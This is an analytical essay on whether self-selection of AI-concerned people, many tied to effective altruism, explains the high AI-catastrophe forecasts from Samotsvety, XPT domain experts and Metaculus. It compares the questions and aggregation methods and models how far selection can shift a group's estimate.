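# Do AI-concerned forecasters select themselves into AI catastrophe questions?

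## The forecasts that differ and the selection explanation

Forecasters put probabilities on future events, and the organisers of tournaments and prediction websites score them once the outcome is known. Since at least 2018, some of these forecasts have been about whether artificial intelligence will kill a large share of humanity, or take control away from humans, before 2100. Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts for decades, and they differ widely. In a large tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster gave human extinction from AI a probability of 0.38%. In September of that year, an invitation-only team with a strong record on more ordinary questions gave an AI takeover a probability of 25%.

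One explanation for the differences between forecasts is who answers. People who already worry about AI, many of them from the effective altruism community, may be more likely to pick these questions on a website, join the teams that publish estimates, or accept an invitation to a tournament. Such a group could report a high number even if the risk were small. This explanation is plausible but easy to overstate, because some of the gap between the published numbers comes from differences in the questions rather than in who answered them.

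### The groups

A superforecaster is someone with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said this work showed that ordinary people could forecast as accurately as experts in some domains, and perhaps more accurately.

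Karger's institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the others were domain experts whom the institute recruited for their knowledge of a subject such as AI rather than for a forecasting record. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. About thirty AI experts answered the AI risk questions, compared with 88 superforecasters.

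Metaculus is a website where anyone with an account can forecast. Its community prediction pools the forecasts of everyone who chose to answer a question, so the group of forecasters may differ from question to question. Samotsvety, by contrast, is a small team that picks its own members. Eleven of them contributed to the AI risk estimates it published in September 2022.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with evidence and reasoning. Its members turn up in the other groups, though EA itself is not a forecasting group. A person is AI-concerned if they believe, before anyone asks, that AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe. Many EA members treat AI risk as a top priority, but some care mainly about poverty or animal welfare. Many people outside the movement are also AI-concerned, while others find AI interesting without fearing it. The distinction between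 EA ties and prior worry matters because the ties are easier to record and are often used as a proxy for the worry.

### The estimates

These forecasts cover different outcomes. Extinction means that no humans remain, although XPT participants forecast a slightly weaker outcome, a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The XPT defines catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of people within five years. Takeover means that AI systems seize control from humans, who might survive.

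The XPT medians in the table come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The Metaculus figure has to be calculated from three forecasts. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked the site's users about a fall of that size within any five-year period, from any cause. In August 2025 the community prediction was 35%. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), a set of linked questions about global disasters, users gave a 30% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be caused by an AI failure, and a 22% chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. Multiplying the three forecasts gives 2.3%, close to the 1.9% that Hadshar quotes from the site.

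| Group | Date | Outcome by 2100 | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Extinction from AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 88 |
| XPT AI domain experts | June–October 2022 | Extinction from AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 29 |
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe (over 10% die within five years) | 2.13% | 88 |
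| XPT AI domain experts | June–October 2022 | AI catastrophe (over 10% die within five years) | 12% | 30 |
| Metaculus users | 2025 | AI catastrophe that cuts the population by 95% or more | about 2% | 398 and 384 on the first two of three linked questions |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover, if no other catastrophe comes before advanced AI | 25% | 11 |

These figures are also different kinds of average. The XPT figures are medians, while Samotsvety dropped its highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Its members' forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so the 25% is far from a consensus.

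### What the questions contribute

The two figures furthest apart in the table, 0.38% and 25%, also measure the least similar outcomes. A takeover need not end in extinction, and if it does, the deaths might come after 2100. Assuming takeover is the only route to extinction, the two figures are consistent if about one takeover in 66 leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Probably few of Samotsvety's forecasters thought a takeover so survivable. To match the XPT experts' 3%, the share would have to be about one in eight, which is more plausible. Samotsvety did not publish an extinction estimate beside its takeover estimate, so we can't tell which share is closer to its forecasters' view.

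The condition in Samotsvety's question, that no other catastrophe comes first, matters much less. Even a 10% chance of such a catastrophe would only lower the 25% to 22.5%.

Conditions about AI itself do change forecasts. After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered went from 0.225% to 1% for extinction by 2100, and the experts from 2% to 6%. In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert on that panel gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Changing the condition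 thus changes one group's forecast by a factor of five, close to the factor of 5.6 between the two XPT groups for a catastrophe of the same size.

Superforecasters can give higher probabilities than experts when the harm is less severe. The same LEAP survey included a much milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70% and the median expert 62%. Superforecasters evidently don't doubt that AI will do harm, and their low forecasts are for harm on an enormous scale.

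The time allowed matters too. After the XPT the institute brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI risk. By Karger's account to Rodriguez and Harris, the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and widened the outcome to include the death of half of humanity together with a large drop in wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Two things changed at once there, so one cannot credit the narrowing to the longer horizon alone. Still, these were the same people, and a new question removed nearly all of a gap that had looked like a clash between believers and unbelievers. (Karger also says at one point in the interview that AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT gave 6% and 1% for extinction from AI. Those are the figures for extinction from every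 cause together.)

On Metaculus, the wording of a question and the method of averaging can change the forecast a lot. The *Ragnarök* and extinction questions are related but separate. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100 and an implied 12.16% chance that the population falls by more than 95%. The 12.16% comes from the community prediction. An aggregate that gives more weight to users with better records put the chance of the same fall at 3.66%. By October 2025, the extinction question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), stood at 1% with about 1,800 forecasters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026) gives a Metaculus mean of 5% for extinction or near-extinction from all causes, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

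Growiec and Prettner also repeat a warning that Metaculus users have an incentive to predict survival, because points won't matter if everyone is dead. The XPT organisers tried to avoid this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other participants will forecast. The two sets of forecasts also cover different dates. XPT forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The record-weighted Metaculus estimate of near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023.

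The XPT gap is more useful for testing selection than its size suggests. Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions in the same months under the same scoring rules, so differences in the questions cannot explain why the experts' median for extinction was about eight times as high. The gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters is larger but much harder to interpret, and any estimate of how much selection contributes to it must allow for the difference between takeover and extinction.

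### The selection explanation

The selection explanation combines two separate claims. The composition claim is that the groups with higher estimates include a disproportionate share of AI-concerned people. The causal claim is that this makes their estimates higher. If the same organisers had gathered people who were equally skilled and well read but not disproportionately worried about AI beforehand, the estimates would have been lower.

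The composition claim has some support. XPT experts had attended effective altruism meetups far more often than XPT superforecasters had. Samotsvety thought its own ties to the movement mattered enough to publish a second takeover estimate, 14%, from the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining.

The composition claim can be true even if the causal claim is false. AI-concerned people think the risk is substantial, so adding them to a group will tend to raise its average, but a high average doesn't show how they came to be in the group. Suppose a team admits people purely for accuracy, and accurate people who read about AI tend to become worried. The team will be full of worried people and its estimate will be high, but nobody was admitted for being worried, and a second team chosen by the same standard would give much the same estimate. Or suppose a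 team does recruit through EA friendships, but its members from outside the movement give the same estimates as those from inside. EA members are then overrepresented, but this doesn't change the forecast.

Evidence for the causal claim has to come from comparing groups, such as volunteers and people whom researchers drew from a list, but such groups seldom differ only in how they were recruited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members surveyed before a public event at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40–60% band for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. The question was slightly changed from one in a 2023 survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5%. Self-selection is an obvious possible explanation for the roughly tenfold difference, since the audience had chosen to attend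 and had not yet heard the speakers. However, the audience chose from bands while the researchers wrote in a number, and more than two years of rapid AI progress separated the surveys. The two groups also differ in many ways besides their level of worry, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to selection.

Two explanations other than selection could account for the same gap. The forecasters with higher estimates may have learned more about AI and raised their estimates as a result. Or they may be better forecasters, though Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts in the XPT performed about equally well on 38 near-term questions.

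Learning is the harder of the two to separate from selection, because under either explanation worried people would know more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about AI safety may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be the ones who read about it. We can't tell which from a single survey, and both are probably true of many individuals. Argument also doesn't reliably close the gap once people have taken sides. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in the XPT left specialists and superforecasters about as far apart as before.

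Superforecasters are also a selected group. They were chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on whether that accuracy carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. Hadshar adds that they are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If social influence can raise effective altruists' estimates, it can presumably lower those of superforecasters.

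Finally, a selected group can still be right. People who call the gas company because they smell gas are a self-selected group, and they give a leak a far higher probability than their neighbours would. Polling the whole street would remove the selection but make the estimate worse. Whether AI-concerned forecasters are like the callers depends on where their concern came from, which cannot be determined by counting how many of them are in a group.

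## How self-selection can shift a group's forecast

A group of forecasters can end up with a higher estimate than the wider population in three ways. People may join because they already think the risk is high. They may join because of something associated with that belief, such as involvement in effective altruism or an interest in AI. Or they may join with ordinary views and become worried afterwards. Only the first two are self-selection, but the group looks the same from outside in all three cases.

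### Belief, traits and later changes of mind

Forecasters can select themselves by what they believe, without an organiser choosing them. Someone who gives human extinction from AI a probability of 20% has a reason to answer the question and publish the answer, while someone who gives it one in a million may think the question isn't worth their time. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, described a similar effect in predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others won't, so anyone who collects predictions from the books will find only the early ones.

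Selection on a trait can happen without anyone thinking about the risk. Survey researchers have long argued that people are more likely to answer a survey if its topic interests them, and Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026) review some of the evidence in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics*. In one experiment they cite, researchers got a higher response rate when they did not tell people that a survey had political content. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* describes an experiment with five topics and samples from five populations whose connection to the topics was already known. The experiment also varied the payment to test whether money weakens the effect of topic interest. If it does, paid forecasters should be less selected for interest in AI than unpaid ones.

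If taking part depends only on a trait, the group's average forecast shifts by the extra share of people with that trait, compared with the population, multiplied by the difference in average belief between people with and without it. Suppose that effective altruists are 10% of a population and 60% of a team, and that they give odds of extinction ten times as high as other people do. The team's average forecast would then be about 1.2%, compared with 0.38% for the population. A team made up entirely of effective altruists would reach 2.9%. For such a team to reach 25%, effective altruists would have to give odds about 140 times as high as other people's. A very high team forecast therefore requires either an enormous difference between effective altruists and other people, or some selection on belief as well, with the team attracting unusually worried effective altruists.

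Suppose a team recruits ten people with typical views, and a year of reading and argument raises their average forecast from 0.4% to 10%. The rise might come from good evidence or from a wish to agree with colleagues, but it isn't selection, since the same year would presumably have changed the minds of ten other recruits too. It would be selection if the average rose because the sceptics got bored and left, without anyone changing their mind. *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (National Research Council, 2013) treats such losses from repeated surveys as a form of nonresponse.

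### How large the shift can be

Let p be a person's chance of taking part, and let x be the log-odds that the person would give if asked. Then:

participants' mean x − population mean x = Cov(p, x) / E(p)

E(p) is the average chance of taking part. The covariance, Cov(p, x), measures how much the chance of taking part and the forecast rise and fall together. It is zero if worried and unworried people are equally likely to join, and positive if worried people are more likely to. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives this formula for surveys that anyone can answer, and notes that it also holds when researchers draw a random sample and some people in it don't reply.

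Suppose half of a population has log-odds of −6 (0.25%) and a 10% chance of taking part, while the other half has log-odds of −4 (1.8%) and a 30% chance. The covariance between log-odds and the chance of taking part is 0.1. Dividing it by the average chance, 0.2, gives a shift of 0.5, which moves the mean log-odds from −5 to −4.5 and the corresponding forecast from 0.67% to 1.1%. Chances of 1% and 3% would produce the same shift, because only the ratio between them matters.

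The number of participants doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger crowd doesn't reduce the shift. Bethlehem's example is a 2005 Dutch book of the year prize, which the public decided by voting on a website. More than 90,000 people voted. Bible societies and Christian media had campaigned for a new translation of the Bible, and 72% of voters chose it, although it was not among the nominated books.

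To apply the formula to AI forecasts, one has to assume how beliefs vary and how they affect participation. Suppose that log-odds in the population follow a normal distribution with a mean of −5.57, which corresponds to the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a standard deviation σ of 2. About two-thirds of people would then give a probability between 0.05% and 2.7%. Suppose also that the chance of taking part rises in proportion to exp(βx), where β measures how strongly belief affects participation. Weighting a normal distribution in this way produces another normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is higher by βσ². (The rule can only be approximate, since no chance can exceed one. It works best when even very worried people seldom take part.)

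Moving from 0.38% to 2% is a shift of 1.68 in log-odds, so β has to be 1.68 divided by 4, or about 0.42. A person with ten times the odds of another would then be about 2.6 times as likely to take part. To reach the XPT experts' 3%, that person would have to be about 3.3 times as likely to take part. To reach 25%, β would have to be about 1.12, making the person about 13 times as likely. The comparison with 25% treats Samotsvety's takeover question as if it were about extinction, so it overstates the selection needed.

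Health research gives a rough idea of how strong selection usually is. UK Biobank invited about nine million people and recruited about 500,000, of whom 11% smoked, compared with 19% of the general population. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) ran simulations loosely based on that study, in which each standard deviation of a trait changed the odds of taking part by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.8. In the AI example, a factor of 1.8 would raise the forecast from 0.38% to about 1.2%. Raising it to 2% would take a factor of about 2.3, and raising it to 25% would take about 9.3. Selection typical of a health study could therefore triple the forecast, but reaching 25% would take much stronger selection. A small team that picks its own members could be that selective, but an open website probably couldn't, unless worried people care far more about AI questions than non-smokers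 care about health studies.

All of this depends heavily on the assumed spread. For two people whose odds differ tenfold, the table shows how many times as likely to take part the one with the higher odds would have to be.

| Standard deviation of log-odds | To reach 2% | To reach 3% | To reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 124 | about 30,000 |
| 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 97 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 13 |
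| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

When people disagree widely, a mild preference for recruiting worried people is enough to shift a group's forecast, because there are plenty of them. If nearly everyone agreed, a group with a very different view would have to come from a tiny minority.

The standard deviation of 2 is an assumption, and the available forecasts don't settle whether it is right. Among XPT participants who gave a figure above zero, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. A normal distribution that wide has a standard deviation of about 4, but much of the width comes from extremely low forecasts, and the upper half of the range fits a standard deviation of about 2.5. These figures also combine superforecasters with experts, so part of the spread comes from the gap between the two groups, which selection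 is supposed to explain. Samotsvety's forecasts suggest a smaller spread. If selection leaves the spread unchanged, as it does under the exponential rule, the team's range of 3% to 91.5% is about what one would expect from a dozen or so people drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8. This is weak evidence, because the team is small and answered a different question. Selection could plausibly produce a gap as large as the one within the XPT, but this arithmetic can't show that it did.

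### Admission for skill or through friends

Many groups admit people for more than one reason. Suppose that among 1,000 possible recruits, 100 are highly skilled forecasters and 100 have friends on the team. If skill and friendship are unrelated, ten people have both. The team admits anyone who has either, so it has 190 members. The 90 members without friends on the team are all highly skilled, because they had no other way in, but only ten of the 100 members with friends are. Skill and friendship are therefore strongly negatively correlated within the team, even though they were unrelated among the recruits.

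Statisticians call this collider bias, because two separate causes "collide" in the decision to admit someone. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prestigious school where academic and sporting ability both help a child get in. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly correlated among the pupils. In another example, from the start of the pandemic, only health workers and people ill enough to need hospital are tested. Health workers then seem to have mild disease, even if their work makes severe disease more likely, because everyone else tested is seriously ill.

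The result depends on how the team combines its criteria. As Griffith and colleagues explain, selection creates no correlation between two causes whose effects multiply exactly. If skill and friendship each triple a person's chance of admission, and having both raises it ninefold, then friends in the team will be as skilled on average as the other members. If having both raises the chance more than ninefold, the friends will be more skilled on average. So if a team hears of people through friends but still insists on a good record from each of them, unlike a team that waives the record for friends, social recruitment may determine which skilled people get in without lowering the standard.

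This matters when someone studies how accuracy relates to concern about AI within a team. If people with effective altruist friends tend to be worried, and the team admits people for their skill or for those friendships, its worried members will have worse records on average. A reader might conclude that good forecasters see little risk, when the pattern comes entirely from the admission rule. The same rule could hide a real tendency for skilled people to be more worried. Adding more records from the same team would not help, because every member was admitted under the same rule.

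### An earlier estimate, for AI timelines

Researchers were trying to measure selection in AI forecasts years before Samotsvety or the XPT, but those forecasts were about when AI would arrive, not about catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, part of a series that dates from about 2015, starts from the idea that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI research, and that within the field, those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Optimistic" here means expecting AI early, not expecting it to go well.

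AI Impacts tested this with a collection of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI to arrive about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI did. AI researchers expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field, and futurists expected it slightly earlier than AGI researchers. AI Impacts reasoned that the effect of selection was probably no larger than these gaps, because other likely causes, such as wishful thinking, would mostly widen them. It also attributed most of the bias to the researchers, since the groups they were compared with were much larger and so should be closer to the views of people in general.

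The gaps between groups skewed the published predictions because researchers made most of them, out of proportion to their numbers. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that published predictions were too early by "roughly decades".

The evidence for this was thin, with only 41 statements made since 2000, including six from futurists and six from people outside all the named groups. AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could explain the differences just as well, since AGI researchers might know more about AI and therefore expect it sooner. If expertise instead makes people more cautious about dates, the effect of selection could be larger than the gaps between groups, so the gaps would not be an upper limit on it. Even if the gaps do show the largest plausible bias, they don't show its likely size, so the conclusion goes further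 than the argument supports. Nobody had recorded what the researchers thought before they entered the field, so selection could not be measured directly.

Later results seem to weaken the idea that self-selection explains forecasts of early dates, though they don't refute it. In the XPT, domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that then took place, but they still underestimated it. If selection had made the experts too optimistic about progress, one would expect them to have overestimated it.

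### Four tests

One way to test for selection is to remove the members whom critics suspect and average the remaining forecasts. Samotsvety did this for its 14% estimate, which excluded highly engaged effective altruists. If the suspected members account for the high forecast, the new average should be close to that of similarly skilled outsiders. If study or skill accounts for it, the average should change little. The test is easy to run, but it can understate selection, because the remaining members may also have joined out of worry or adopted the removed members' views in team discussions. It can also overstate selection, because the removed members may have read the most about AI, in which case a fall in the average would partly reflect lost knowledge.

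Sampling from a defined list helps researchers deal with self-selection among the people who answer, because they can compare those who reply with those who don't, or ask a random sample of the non-responders again. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI venues and checked for participation bias among the 2,778 who answered. Bethlehem's comparison of Dutch election surveys in 2006 suggests how much sampling from a list can help. Three polls based on web panels missed the parties' results by an average of 1.27 to 2 seats, even after reweighting, while a survey that drew people at random from the population register missed by 0.36.

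A list also shows how many people didn't answer, which limits how far selection can have moved the result. According to Bethlehem, the largest possible shift is the standard deviation of the answers multiplied by √(1/E(p) − 1), where E(p) is the average probability of answering. If the answers are averaged in log-odds and have a standard deviation of 2, selection cannot move the average from 0.38% to 2% if more than about 59% of people answer, or to 25% if more than about 17% do. These are worst cases, in which everyone with high estimates answers and nobody else does. A low response rate makes a large bias possible but doesn't show that there is one. The National Research Council describes 59 studies in which the response rate had very little correlation with the measured bias.

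Reweighting the answers is a poor substitute for a high response rate if surveyors lack the right information about people who didn't reply. The National Research Council cites American surveys on volunteering. People who volunteer also answer surveys more often, even within each demographic group, so adjusting for demographics can't remove the bias. Researchers who worry about AI could likewise be more likely to respond than others of the same age, seniority and subject. A list of AI researchers also can't correct for selection into AI research itself, which was AI Impacts' concern.

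Researchers can separate selection from later changes of mind by recording people's forecasts before they join a group and again after they have studied or argued with others. High forecasts at the start point to selection, while a later rise among the same people points to something that happened after they joined. Discussion in the XPT barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters, which suggests that most of their disagreement predated the tournament. But the experts may have learned about AI years earlier, so their first forecasts in the tournament don't show what they thought before they took up the subject. Researchers also need a comparison group that stays outside, because news about AI may change everyone's forecasts at once. They must also keep the first forecasts of people who later drop out, so they can check whether sceptics were more likely to leave.

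If high estimates of AI risk come from forecasting skill, better forecasters should give higher estimates. Researchers can test this by scoring people on questions that have already resolved and checking whether accuracy correlates with their long-range forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero in the XPT. This counts against the skill explanation but doesn't establish selection, since worried people might know more about AI without being better at forecasting in general. The test works best in a broad group that admitted everyone by the same criteria, because mixed criteria can create or hide a correlation. It also assumes that short-range accuracy carries over to forecasts for 2100.

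## Who answers the AI catastrophe questions on Metaculus

Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone with an account, so nearly all the selection there is self-selection. If worried people can raise an estimate simply by taking part, the effect should be visible there. But in 2022 the site's forecasts implied only about a 2% chance that AI would cut the human population by 95% or more before 2100. The figure later rose to about 7% and then fell back to about 2%. Samotsvety's forecasters, who were invited, had given AI takeover a 25% chance.

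### How a forecast gets into the aggregate

Some people hear of Metaculus through effective altruism. christian, who posts for Metaculus on the Effective Altruism Forum, has invited readers there to join a team dedicated to forecasting AI, a technology that "promises both enormous risks and opportunities for society". Other routes to the site have little to do with AI. In early 2025 a banner above jzima's extinction question advertised a contest with the asset manager Bridgewater, with $25,000 in prizes and a separate leaderboard for undergraduates. The same banner advertised a contest with questions curated by Scott Alexander, whose blog is popular with effective altruists.

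Metaculus is free to join, and users don't stake money on their answers as they would in a prediction market. This suits people who enjoy forecasting, whatever they think of AI. People concerned about AI may also take part because they want a public number that policymakers will notice.

Selection can be strongest when users choose which questions to answer. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had forecast whether humans would go extinct before 2100, but only 76 had forecast whether AI would cut the population below 5,000. The difference is partly because the first question opened in 2017 and the second in August 2024. Still, most users who forecast extinction evidently did not forecast the AI question, and those who did may be unusually worried. A commenter on *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* also suspected that people more interested in existential risk will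 take part in these forecasts more often.

*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, compares two questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, about whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The one written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks AI-caused extinction is highly likely, stood at 13%, and the one by Martin Randall stood at 5%. People who share Yudkowsky's views may be more likely to find his question, which could explain part of the gap. But the two questions also pay out differently. Yudkowsky's returns everyone's stakes before the outcome is known, which removes some of the incentive to bet on survival, so the gap can't all be due to selection.

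When users enter a forecast, they can see the current community prediction beside the slider. Casual visitors can simply agree with it, which would dampen the effect of any change in who visits. The community prediction is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight, so people who follow AI closely and keep updating count for more than people who answered once in 2019 and forgot about it. If the people who keep returning are also the most worried, the community prediction will gradually rise without anyone joining or changing their mind.

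### Evidence about the members

No public breakdown shows how many of the people answering the catastrophe questions are effective altruists, or how worried they were about AI before they joined Metaculus, so the evidence is all indirect.

Metaculus surveyed its users in 2023. *Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results* (christian, 2023) describes features that users wanted, such as multiple-choice questions and more questions that resolve quickly, but doesn't mention affiliation or views on AI. The survey would be an unreliable basis for estimating the share of effective altruists, because Metaculus advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum and, in a post by Williams, on LessWrong, a site where many people worry about AI. It also invited people who only read forecasts. And a survey of the whole site can't show who answered a particular question unless someone links the replies to accounts.

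Surveys of effective altruists or LessWrong readers could show what share of those groups uses Metaculus, but the selection explanation depends on what share of Metaculus forecasters belongs to those groups. Even if half of a small movement used a very large site, the movement's members could still be a tiny minority of the site's users.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, lists five grants to Metaculus totalling about $11.9 million. It filed one of them, $532,400 for forecasting tournaments, under risks from advanced AI. The largest was $5.5 million, which Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) dates to May 2022. Open Philanthropy hoped this grant would help it and others plan for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended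 $750,000 grant to Metaculus from Jaan Tallinn, in a round that also supported many AI safety organisations.

Funders with these priorities probably influence which questions the site asks. The LessWrong wiki page *Forecasting and Prediction* describes Metaculus questions as mainly about geopolitics, the coronavirus pandemic and topics of interest to effective altruism. But funding doesn't determine who answers, and a grantmaker that wants accurate forecasts has no reason to want only worried forecasters.

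Donations are slightly more direct evidence about the users themselves. FSO reports in *Metaculus Community Giving Report* that forecasters gave $21,966 of their prize winnings to organisations aligned with effective altruism between January 2023 and August 2025. About 155 people donated. The Long-Term Future Fund heads the list of recipients, but most of the top ten work on global poverty or animal welfare. Metaculus passes winnings on to a set list of organisations, so the donors' choices may partly reflect the options available. The report suggests that the site has a fair number of users sympathetic to effective altruism, but it doesn't show that they are worried about AI or that they answer the catastrophe questions.

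80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of effective altruism, judges in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that Metaculus forecasts seem to come from people who are "unusually into AI". It offers no membership data, and it is discussing when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive rather than AI catastrophe. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Using the same definition of AGI, XPT superforecasters in 2022 gave it a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s.

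Interest may well explain part of that difference, though the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT. It can't fully explain the Metaculus forecast, whose median put AGI about 50 years away as recently as 2020. Either the members were less interested in AI then, or people interested in AI can expect AGI late as well as early.

More importantly, people can be interested in AI without being concerned about it. An enthusiast who expects AGI soon and expects it to go well would bring the timeline forward and pull the extinction forecast down. Metaculus seems to have many such people. In October 2025, the community prediction on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 2%, from 142 forecasters. The question assumes AGI arrives, so early timelines can't raise the answer much. The 2% is close to the 1% that XPT superforecasters gave for extinction by 2100 if AGI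 arrived by 2070, so the two groups disagree far more about when AGI will arrive than about extinction.

### The questions and their forecasts

The *Ragnarök* estimate of near-extinction from AI is the product of three forecasts, listed in the first three rows of the table below. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* counts AI as the cause only if the catastrophe results "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)".

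lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, asks for a single number instead, and comes closest to the XPT's extinction question. Its rule on causes is different from that of the *Ragnarök* series. AI must have been substantially involved in the year before the event, and the event must have been extremely unlikely without it. A war in which AI played an essential but secondary part might therefore count here and not in the older series.

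| Question | October 2024 | Early 2025 | Latest | Forecasters at latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by 10% or more within five years, any cause | 30% | 33% | 33% (October 2025) | 413 |
| If it does, AI is the cause | 37% | 40% | 25% (June 2026) | 468 |
| If AI is the cause, the fall reaches 95% | 68% | 50% | 22% (August 2025) | about 240 |
| Product of the three: near-extinction from AI | 7.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% | – |
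| AI cuts the population below 5,000 | – | 2% | 2% (October 2025) | 76 |
| Humans extinct five years after AGI | – | 7% | 2% (October 2025) | 142 |
| Humans extinct before 2100, any cause | – | 1% | 1% (October 2025) | about 1,800 |

The third *Ragnarök* forecast is very unstable. It was 68% when 226 people had answered and 45% when 241 had. Fifteen more people could hardly have moved the median that far unless existing users also revised their forecasts or old forecasts lost weight. Replacing 22% with 45% in the latest column would double the product, to 3.7%. A couple of dozen active users could probably halve or double the figure quoted as "the Metaculus estimate" for AI near-extinction.

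The 2022 figures were lower. The record-weighted estimate was 1.56% in June, and Hadshar quotes 1.9%. The figure had risen to 7.5% by October 2024, but this isn't quite comparable with the June figure, because it comes from the community prediction and the June one doesn't. Most of the fall since then comes from the third question, but Metaculus's forecast on the second also fell, from 40% early in 2025 to 25% in June 2026, while the number of forecasters kept growing. If AI's growing prominence had been drawing more and more worried people to the question, one would expect the forecast to have risen.

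In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave 6.6% for near-extinction from AI and 2% for a population below 5,000. The two figures are roughly consistent because the questions cover different outcomes, as a reply to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* pointed out about a similar pair. Near-extinction here means a 95% fall in population, which would leave about 400 million people alive. On another Metaculus question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million. Multiplying 6.6% by 22% gives 1.5%, which is close to 2%.

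### Why the number is so low

The low forecasts from 2022 fit poorly with the selection explanation. Hadshar compares Metaculus's 3.99% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity with 2.13% from the XPT's superforecasters and 12% from its AI experts. Metaculus was closer to the superforecasters, even though it was open to anyone, had funding and publicity from effective altruism, and let users choose their questions, while XPT participants had to answer a set list. On near-extinction, Metaculus's 1.9% was closer to the experts' 3%, but this overstates their agreement because Metaculus asked about a 95% fall in population, a much easier threshold to meet than the XPT's fewer than 5,000 survivors.

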